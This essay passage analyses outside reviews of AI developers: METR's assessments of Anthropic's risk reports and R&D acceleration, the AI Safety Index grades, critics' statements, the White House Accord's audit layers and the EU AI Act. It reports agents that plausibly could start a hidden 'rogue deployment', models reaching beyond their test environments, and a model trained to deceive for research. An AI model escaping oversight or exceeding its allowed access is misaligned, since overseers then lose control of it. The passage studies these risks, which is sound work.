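METR also questioned what Anthropic had set out to measure. Anthropic's argument was about AI fully automating research, but AI could greatly speed up research before then, which could also be dangerous. By November, the speed of research had become the central issue in METR's work on Anthropic.

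METR said it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field of research. Anthropic was right about this model but had not shown why, which gives little reassurance about its next assessment, when the model will be more capable and the risk may be less clearly low.

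METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and survey data that it did not publish in full. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave material out, or determine how much more Anthropic could have published.

### Checking an argument and building one

In all these reviews, METR started from a text that Anthropic had written. Suppose the tutoring company argues in a report that its chatbot does not make pupils dependent on it, citing a survey of teachers. A reviewer checking the report can point out that the survey is too small, but the company has already decided that dependence is the issue and that teachers are the people to ask. If the reviewer built her own argument instead, she might start with exam results and records of pupils' sessions, and find that pupils are not dependent but have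 stopped practising long division, a problem that isn't in the company's report.

Checking a developer's own risk assessment is quicker than doing an independent one. It also leaves the developer with the burden of showing that its product is safe, and commits the developer to claims that people can later hold against it. An independent assessment costs more, needs more access and can contain the reviewer's own mistakes. METR said in 2025 that it wanted to see both, partly because an outsider might consider different threats.

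METR attempted its own assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used them. METR studied what the models could do, how they behaved and how well the companies monitored them. It concluded that the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running on their own without people's knowledge.

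Because the study covered four companies, METR did not have to adopt any one developer's account of the danger. METR says in its summary that the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except in the cases it points out. But the companies had volunteered, and METR could not have required them to take part.

### Eleven weeks of internal data

METR's longest study of a single company ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any speedup was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop the pace from rising further.

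Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on the efficiency of its training methods, figures on computing power and staff numbers, surveys and internal analyses. METR's list, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also includes about 15 interviews with key staff. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own better successors.) The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld information in a few cases. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so in that respect it had less evidence than in the Frontier Risk Report.

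METR's main public evidence comes from an index in which Anthropic combines its models' scores on many tests. METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two years at its historical rate.

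The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

The reviewers also drew on evidence they could not publish. Most of them judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Their estimate covers only well-specified tasks, such as coding problems with an answer that a computer can check, and is much weaker evidence about open-ended work.

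METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these polls little weight because a researcher who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for the results.

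METR also found nothing likely to halt the trend within a year, such as a shortage of data or computing power. It was not very sure of this, because its understanding changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

### Two versions of the August report

These figures mattered because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company would reach it when AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic planned to have made its models much harder to steal and to be closely monitoring its own AI development.

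In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR also read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

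METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the 11-week study, agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But the reviewers thought these models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. KSL quotes them as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

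Anthropic's public statement may have been literally correct, since 1.97 is less than two. But readers would not have guessed that the estimate was so close to two, or that Anthropic considered it plausible that the threshold had been crossed. METR could show this only because it had read both versions.

METR did another review of the same report on much weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. METR agreed to this review before October, when Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like that of its own risk assessors and gave up its veto over their findings.

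### Anthropic's reasons for the redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages on its 11-week study. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could say that the company had done so and whether a conclusion depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

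Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, explained further in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right decision.

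McCandlish has a point, because a study warning that AI progress is too fast should not show other companies how to go faster. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and also had commercial reasons for secrecy. Outsiders cannot tell which reason explains a given redaction. In 2025 METR examined the redactions and declared them justified. This time, Brinsa notes, METR recorded Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

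According to Rodriguez, the philosopher Toby Ord objected to the 1.9 figure because one of the models in the data came from a much larger training run, which usually produces a single jump in ability. If METR had allowed for that, the scores would show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were just the part Anthropic had left unredacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris may well be right, but neither Ord nor the rest of the public can examine that evidence, so Ord cannot answer him.

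thezvi suggests that Congress use a subpoena to obtain the full report. Legislators could then check METR's reasoning even if the details stayed secret from Anthropic's competitors.

### Premises METR questioned and one it did not

METR's reviews cast doubt on several of Anthropic's factual premises. After METR's questions, Anthropic withdrew its claim that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. METR showed that the employee survey could not support the conclusion Anthropic drew from it. METR also gave good reason to doubt that the speed-up was still clearly below two. It could do this in each case because it had access to internal evidence or staff and Anthropic had made a claim specific enough to test.

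The finding about speed also bears on Anthropic's strategy, because a company that uses each model to build the next one faster has less time to check whether the new one is safe. But METR's mandate was to measure the acceleration and assess the risk. It did not cover whether Anthropic should be building such models at all, or whether the company was right that careful developers should build them because others would anyway.

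A finding of high risk would not have settled that question either, because Anthropic could have agreed that its models were dangerous and replied that its rivals' models would be worse. To judge this reply, METR would have had to study how competitors respond to Anthropic and decide how much risk a company may impose on everyone else to influence an industry. METR's experience in testing models would be some help in studying competitors but very little in deciding how much risk is acceptable.

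### Who could request a review

Anthropic decided when most of these reviews would happen. It described its 2025 report as practice for possible future duties, so its policy did not require METR's review at that stage. McCandlish says that earlier in 2026 the company began the process that led to the 11-week study, because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

The Responsible Scaling Policy also gives a role to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust may request an external review of a risk report but had not requested one for the August report. METR reviewed parts of that report by arrangement with Anthropic.

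If the Trust had made the request, management would have had less control over the timing and choice of the review. But the Trust does not have to request a review. A request also does not stop anything by itself, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release.

Anthropic can also change the standard that reviewers apply. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the changes to its policy since the previous report, including an updated threshold for automated research and new rules for how risk reports are governed and reviewed. METR was therefore assessing Anthropic against a standard that Anthropic had set and recently revised, though a company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more.

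### The threshold and the training delay

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its study, Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so it did not have to concede that METR was right about July. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic did not say in the filing what it would do next, only that it was evaluating the implications.

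On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and would continue smaller-scale research.

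The order of events does not show that METR's findings led to either decision. Anthropic already had the data METR analysed, and on 12 September, while the study was under way, Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down. On the day METR published, McCandlish said that Anthropic would soon report where it stood against its policy and announce new safety measures. METR may have added to the pressure on Anthropic, but it had no power to require a declaration or a delay.

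The delay affected how fast Anthropic builds more capable models, which is closer to a strategic commitment than anything METR had recommended in 2025. But Anthropic had only postponed the next model and still planned to start training it in January.

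## Critics who judge company strategy without inside access

Unlike METR, critics without an invitation can question a company's whole strategy whenever they like. But they have to work from published documents, leaks and whatever the companies choose to tell them.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It grades AI companies on safety twice a year. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies in the United States, Europe and China.

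The institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing and "existential safety". The last domain covers how well a company has prepared for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The institute says leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address this.

Most of the evidence comes from company documents, research papers, safety benchmarks and news reports. The institute also sends each company a survey of 35 questions. Seven outside volunteer experts then give letter grades in the domains they know best, and each decides how much each indicator should count. The institute averages their grades within each domain and then averages the six domain grades.

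Some of the reviewers' indicators concern a company's premises, such as whether it supplies AI to armed forces and whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A frontier developer is unlikely to ask an auditor it has hired to examine such questions.

In July no company scored above C+ overall or above D+ on existential safety:

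| Company | Overall | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

The reviewers said that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy" for very capable AI, and did better than the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. Several wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards recursive self-improvement and risking an irreversible loss of control. One called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another objected to relying on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because "detection is not prevention".

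### Weaknesses of the grades

Existential safety makes up only a sixth of the overall grade, so Anthropic's B+ for sharing information counts as much as its D+ for existential safety. For readers who think losing control of AI matters far more than transparency, the separate domain grades are more useful than the overall C+.

The institute admits it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little about its practices. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint", although METR had already published several reviews of its risk reports. The reviewer may have used a strict definition of an audit.

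NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that the French company Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the framework did not suit its way of developing AI. Mistral makes open models, which anyone can download and modify. Its objection is fair for some indicators. For example, companies earn credit for preventing users from training a model's safeguards away, which is much harder once users have their own copy. But Mistral could have published a safety framework for open models, and it had none.

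Mistral also ignored the survey, although Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, says the institute contacted it "many, many times". Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a company that refuses loses credit for refusing, and perhaps again for the information it withheld.

The institute chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but it campaigns on AI, so it is not neutral. Four months after the grades came out, Tegmark and one of the seven reviewers, David Krueger, signed a public statement against Anthropic. Anthropic had still ranked first in July, whether or not the two already held those views.

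### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning promises to pause. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic had promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that this promise could have forced Anthropic to pause even if its competitors carried on.

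In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version without that unilateral commitment. It replaced the commitment with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that the company publishes and grades itself against, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world would be no safer if one company paused while the others moved ahead quickly.

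Kaplan is right if a pause by Anthropic would have no effect on its rivals, but every company can reason the same way. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further. One of the Index's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from existing chatbots.

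The old commitment gave reviewers a standard for challenging Anthropic's strategy. If they had shown that a model was too dangerous for its safeguards, Anthropic would have had to stop or openly break that commitment. Under the new policy, it can accept the same finding and cite its competitors as a reason to continue.

Outsiders can follow changes to Anthropic's policies because the company publishes the old versions. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* compared versions and found that the company had not fully kept a promise to define its next level of safeguards in advance. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that Anthropic had revised the system in 2024.

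### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control. They say the company uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, even though it has weakened its pledges and lobbied for rules that serve its interests. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power.

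Much of the evidence came from Anthropic. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company's filing for its stock market listing described a potential competitive advantage from a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next. The Center for AI Safety also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. The uninvited critics thus benefited from the access Anthropic had given METR.

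At least 80 prominent people signed the petition at first, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and the total later passed 1,000. The signers include two Nobel laureates, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and the leaders of groups that want to pause AI development. Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, also signed. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, as saying the signers "disagree on almost everything".

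The range of signers makes it harder for Anthropic to dismiss the statement as the work of one faction. It probably also explains why the statement doesn't propose an alternative, since the signers would not have agreed on one. As Exame points out, the statement is an accusation about the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. Amodei came closest to a reply on the day of the listing, in remarks reported in WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. He called the pull between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company". He compared AI development to a car that could suddenly go 200 miles an hour, and said Anthropic would drive at 90 and use the rest of the gain to build its models properly. He also promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident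 its systems were safe.

Amodei had already answered another critic, Nathan Calvin, at length. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarises Amodei's list of decisions in which Anthropic gave something up, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. These examples are evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety before revenue, but they do not show that it should be competing at the frontier.

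### The case for taking part

A company can warn about a technology while building it without contradicting itself, if it believes others would build it less carefully. Anthropic's strategy depends on such a belief. The full argument is that someone will build powerful AI anyway, that a careful company at the frontier improves the outcome, and that this benefit outweighs any harm the company does by speeding up the race.

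Futurism's *The CEO of Anthropic Has a Framed Picture of a Giant Robot* quotes a 2024 *Time* interview in which Amodei defended the claim about inevitability. He said he would prefer an ideal world, but that companies and nations compete, and that "a very powerful economic train" can be halted only briefly and in extraordinary circumstances. Public evidence supports part of his argument, since eight other companies in the Index are also developing advanced AI and the work would continue if Anthropic closed.

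The claim that no agreement could stop all the developers is less clearly true. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a temporary global suspension of frontier development, but only if no competitor used it to get ahead, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026). OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow development. The Future of Life Institute notes that none of the companies has offered to move first. The companies would behave the same way whether AI was unstoppable or they needed governments to make them stop together. Some evidence about what rivals and governments would accept is private, and some will not exist until somebody offers them a deal they can verify.

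The second claim is that a careful company does some good by being at the frontier. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reports that Anthropic believes leading on safety requires building advanced models. It describes the company's researchers training a model to deceive so they could look for ways to correct it. Fortune (2026) reports a less flattering account from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that staff were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would act as responsibly.

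Anthropic's published research and its grades, which were the best or joint best in five of the Index's six domains, are public evidence for this claim. Other leading companies also adopted policies like the Responsible Scaling Policy after Anthropic published it. But the most careful company may still not be careful enough, and a company with that much influence can also make it easier for others to lower their standards, as the Index's reviewer feared in the case of the pause commitment.

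*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports a further objection from the commentator Liron Shapira, who said that if Anthropic is building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Rob Miles, debating him, thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem but that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

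Anthropic holds better evidence than its outside critics do. Its records would show how often safety staff have asked for a delay and what happened when they did. Outsiders saw the equivalent records at Meta only because of a lawsuit. But nobody can observe what the industry would have become without Anthropic.

The claim about speed is the hardest to defend from public evidence. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* argues that Anthropic, by concentrating on coding, has advanced recursive self-improvement more aggressively than any other company. METR's finding supports the view that Anthropic is moving fast, but the question is whether other companies move faster because of it. Release dates and investment figures are public, but rivals also react to one another, so changes in those figures are hard to attribute to Anthropic. Messages showing that a rival's managers decided to hurry because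 of Anthropic would be much stronger evidence, but only the rivals would have them. Anthropic would know whether it had ever rushed a model to beat a competitor.

Even a critic with complete records would still have to make a judgement. Suppose Anthropic's existence brought dangerous AI forward by six months but also produced better methods for controlling it. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how much those methods reduce the danger and what people could have done with the extra six months. Nobody can measure either with much confidence.

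### Publicity and its results

Outside critics have the widest mandate of any reviewers because they can question a company's whole strategy and the company cannot fire them. But they may still have reasons to hold back. The Center for AI Safety says that Anthropic's leaders provide nearly all the funding for the AI safety field, and that researchers avoid criticising the company for fear of losing grants or jobs. This is an opponent's account, but the dependence it describes could grow because Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares.

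Publicity is the critics' only means of enforcement, and its documented effects are small. The Future of Life Institute hopes the Index will create "reputational pressure". In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) counted it as a win for transparency that five companies answered the survey for the winter edition. Five companies also answered in 2026, but xAI was no longer among them. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework, though legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were also approaching. The signers of the November statement were trying to reach investors, but investors raised Anthropic's value from about $1.5 trillion at the offer price to $1.75 trillion by the end of its first day of trading.

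The clearest case of a company changing course concerns severance agreements. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a summary of a post critical of Anthropic, reports that the company had hidden non-disparagement clauses in theirs and backed down after the public criticised OpenAI for similar ones. This changed how Anthropic treated its staff but not its strategy.

WPXI reported that Amodei's September call for a slowdown was a response to Coxon's resignation, but Coxon had been an insider. Anthropic announced its training delay 12 days after the November statement, but by then Amodei had been urging a slower pace for more than two months. The Index recommended in July that Anthropic restore its pause commitment, and in November the statement's signers were still criticizing the company for weakening its pledges.

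## Audit and assessment rules in the United States, the European Union and Canada

Outside critics can ask a company anything, but it need not answer. An official rule can require the company to undergo a review, and the rule's wording largely determines what the reviewer examines. The White House's accord with six AI companies is voluntary, the European Union's AI Act is binding law, and Canada has a directive for its federal agencies. Of the three, the Canadian directive goes furthest in making people explain why they want a system at all, though a poor explanation does not stop the project.

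### The test in the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) The text is one page long. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company should set up four layers of controls and audits:

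1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or accessing technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
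4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and outside auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The internal team and the outside auditor therefore both check the controls against what the company itself intended them to do, which is verification in Boehm's sense.

Suppose the tutoring company has software meant to flag any conversation in which a pupil mentions self-harm. If an auditor found that it missed a third of these conversations, she would report a failure. Now suppose a second program alerts the designers whenever sessions get shorter, so that they can make the chatbot harder to leave. If it sends every alert on time, it is operating as intended, and under this test the auditor would have nothing to report, even if its purpose appalled her.

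The Accord's opening, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), applies the same idea to the products, which should behave "as intended". Even the rule against hacking covers only unintended access. That limit makes sense because some customers pay for models to break into their own systems and find weaknesses. But a company that decides what a model is for also largely decides which break-ins count as failures.

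The test does suit the problem that came just before the Accord. Infosecurity Magazine points out that three of the signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The companies had not intended this, so an auditor checking whether the controls worked as intended would have had failures to report.

The Accord is much less useful on the pace of development, a question the companies' own leaders had raised earlier that month. Amodei had called for slower development of new models until safeguards caught up, and Altman and Musk had agreed with him. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that the psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, observed that the Accord does not mention pacing. Auditors could find every control in order at a company that was still moving too fast. Alex Pascal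 of the Berkman Klein Center, quoted in WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), thinks the risks will fall only with legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" between developers. Those dynamics involve strategic commitments, which none of the four layers covers.

### What the Accord leaves to the companies

As the AI governance expert Luiza Jarovsky noted, the Accord does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls". It also does not propose a way to measure them. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that it lets AI firms define safety on their own terms. Wheeler (2026) similarly objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to set the scope and scale of their own oversight.

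Companies can also choose their own auditors, because the government does not select or approve them. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* says the accord's text does not specify auditors' qualifications, standards of independence, testing methods or any duty to publish the results. A company can therefore write the auditor's instructions and keep the report private. Under similar conditions, Raji and colleagues could hardly tell a third-party audit from a company's audit of itself.

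Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules for auditors. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope, runs the tests and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. She wants every report to state what the auditor left out. A school would then learn that nobody had examined the tutoring company's pricing, but the auditor would still have no authority to examine it.

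The vagueness has some advantages. National Law Review argues that a requirement for effective controls and independent testing may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules, because the technology changes quickly. The vagueness also lets an ambitious company give its auditor a broad brief. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the text specifies no single testing method and that the companies are to meet regularly to work out standards. Nothing in the Accord would prevent them from agreeing that auditors should examine deployment goals, but they have little reason to do so, and none of the commitments published since September suggests that they plan to.

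### Whether the board committee could go further

The board committee is the layer most likely to question a premise. Its job is to make sure the company deals with "any issues identified", and the Accord does not limit those issues to faulty controls. Directors also have powers that an auditor lacks, such as a vote on replacing the chief executive. If the same control failed before three consecutive releases, a committee could reasonably conclude that the release schedule was at fault. According to National Law Review, this layer may be significant because the hardest safety questions can involve competing corporate aims, such as releasing a model quickly when tests have found unresolved risks.

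But the committee will mostly read reports by people who have answered the narrower question. The Accord does not specify how the committee should work or what it must do when an auditor finds something serious. It also does not give any committee the power to halt a release, a power that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has.

In December the White House described the committee's first task even more modestly. According to Reuters, each company will aim to have its committee meet to "review its compliance with the Accord". Directors who did only this would ask whether the company had formed a team and hired an auditor. They could also discuss whether the company should be selling a particular product, but their ordinary authority as directors allowed them to do that before anyone signed the Accord.

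### Deadlines and enforcement

The Accord itself contained no dates. The six signatories, with xAI now part of SpaceX, agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls.
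- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have held a meeting of its board committee.

The companies must hire the auditors a month before these internal standards are due, even though the auditors will probably measure the companies against them. An auditor who starts early might be asked to help write the standards, and Desai warns that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it assesses controls it helped design. No date has been set for the auditors to finish.

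The Accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the US committee that reviews foreign investments criticizes the Accord's wording. The signers only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and the negotiator writes that a government lawyer would strike such language from a binding agreement. The Accord's last lines are firmer and state that the companies are committed to the measures whether or not the law requires them.

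The Federal Trade Commission may offer one legal route to enforcement. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that the commission could treat a company that broke its public commitment as deceptive. The commission would have a fairly clear case against a company that hired no auditor, but a much weaker one if the auditor had a very narrow brief, because the company never promised a broader one.

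The signers accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. If Congress kept the present wording, auditors would gain legal backing but would still check controls against the company's own intentions.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system's "intended purpose" as the use for which the provider, usually the developer, intends it, including the specific context and conditions of use. Regulators find this purpose in the provider's instructions, sales material and statements, and technical documentation.

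Much depends on this purpose, including whether a system counts as "high-risk". That category includes many uses of AI in hiring, lending, policing and education, which the Act lists in Annex III. The list includes software intended to evaluate what pupils have learned, including when the results guide their further learning. It may not include a chatbot that only answers questions about fractions. The tutoring company could therefore reduce its duties by describing its product modestly, but it would have to do so consistently. A brochure promising schools that the chatbot would assess every pupil would count as evidence of the purpose.

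A system's purpose can also place it outside the Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the law with this year's amendments marked, includes an exemption for systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

The provider of a high-risk system must make sure that it meets the Act's requirements, under an article reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. One requirement is to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider works through roughly these steps:

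1. It identifies the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose.
2. It estimates those risks, along with the risks from misuse that it can reasonably foresee.
3. It adds further risks that come to light once the system is in use.
4. It adopts measures to reduce the risks until what remains is "acceptable", and tests the system against measures and thresholds suited to its intended purpose.

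Covering foreseeable misuse makes this broader than the test in the Accord. If pupils are likely to ask a mathematics chatbot for advice about their depression, the company cannot ignore that risk on the grounds that it built the chatbot to teach algebra.

But the same article also limits the assessment to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design and development, or by supplying adequate technical information. Wrong marks and confusing explanations qualify, as does a chatbot that coaxes pupils to stay when they type goodbye, because the company can redesign it. Charging by the minute is neither a design feature nor a gap in the instructions, so the company could argue that its risk assessment need not cover the pricing that encourages the coaxing. It could argue the same about any risk that only withdrawing the product would remove.

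For most uses on the high-risk list, including those in education, the provider checks its own compliance and no outside body has to approve the system first. The provider decides what the product is for, lists the risks of that purpose and judges whether they are acceptable. National regulators can examine its documents and dispute its conclusions.

Regulators can also act without relying on the provider's account of itself. If a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or other public interests, a regulator can require the company to deal with the risk. This power is the Act's best route for someone who wants to object that a well-built system is a bad idea. But it takes effect late, because the regulator must first learn of the particular system and find that it presents a risk, and by then thousands of schools may already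 use it.

The Act handles a change of purpose better than Axon's agreement with its ethics board did. A customer who repurposes a system in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Under a similar rule, turning Axon's police drone into a drone for schools would have required a new review. But the Act requires only a new round of risk management, without any debate about whether the new purpose should be pursued.

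### Assessing the effect on people's rights

The Act separately requires some deployers (organisations that use high-risk systems) to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using such a system. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, except where the system helps run critical infrastructure. It also covers any company that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

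The assessment must describe:

- how the deployer will use the system, in line with its intended purpose;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- the specific harms they could suffer, taking into account what the provider has disclosed;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints.

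A state school that used the tutoring chatbot to assess pupils would be a deployer. Its staff know the pupils, so they may notice risks the company missed, for example that the loneliest children would talk to the chatbot longest. They also know that the school pays by the minute. But they rely on the company's definition of the intended purpose, and nothing on the list requires them to explain why the school needs a chatbot or whether another teacher would do more good.

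A bad result does not block the system either. The deployer sends the result to the national regulator but does not need its approval. The school can still refuse to buy the system because of what it found, which is more than Axon's board or OpenAI's council could do about a product they opposed.

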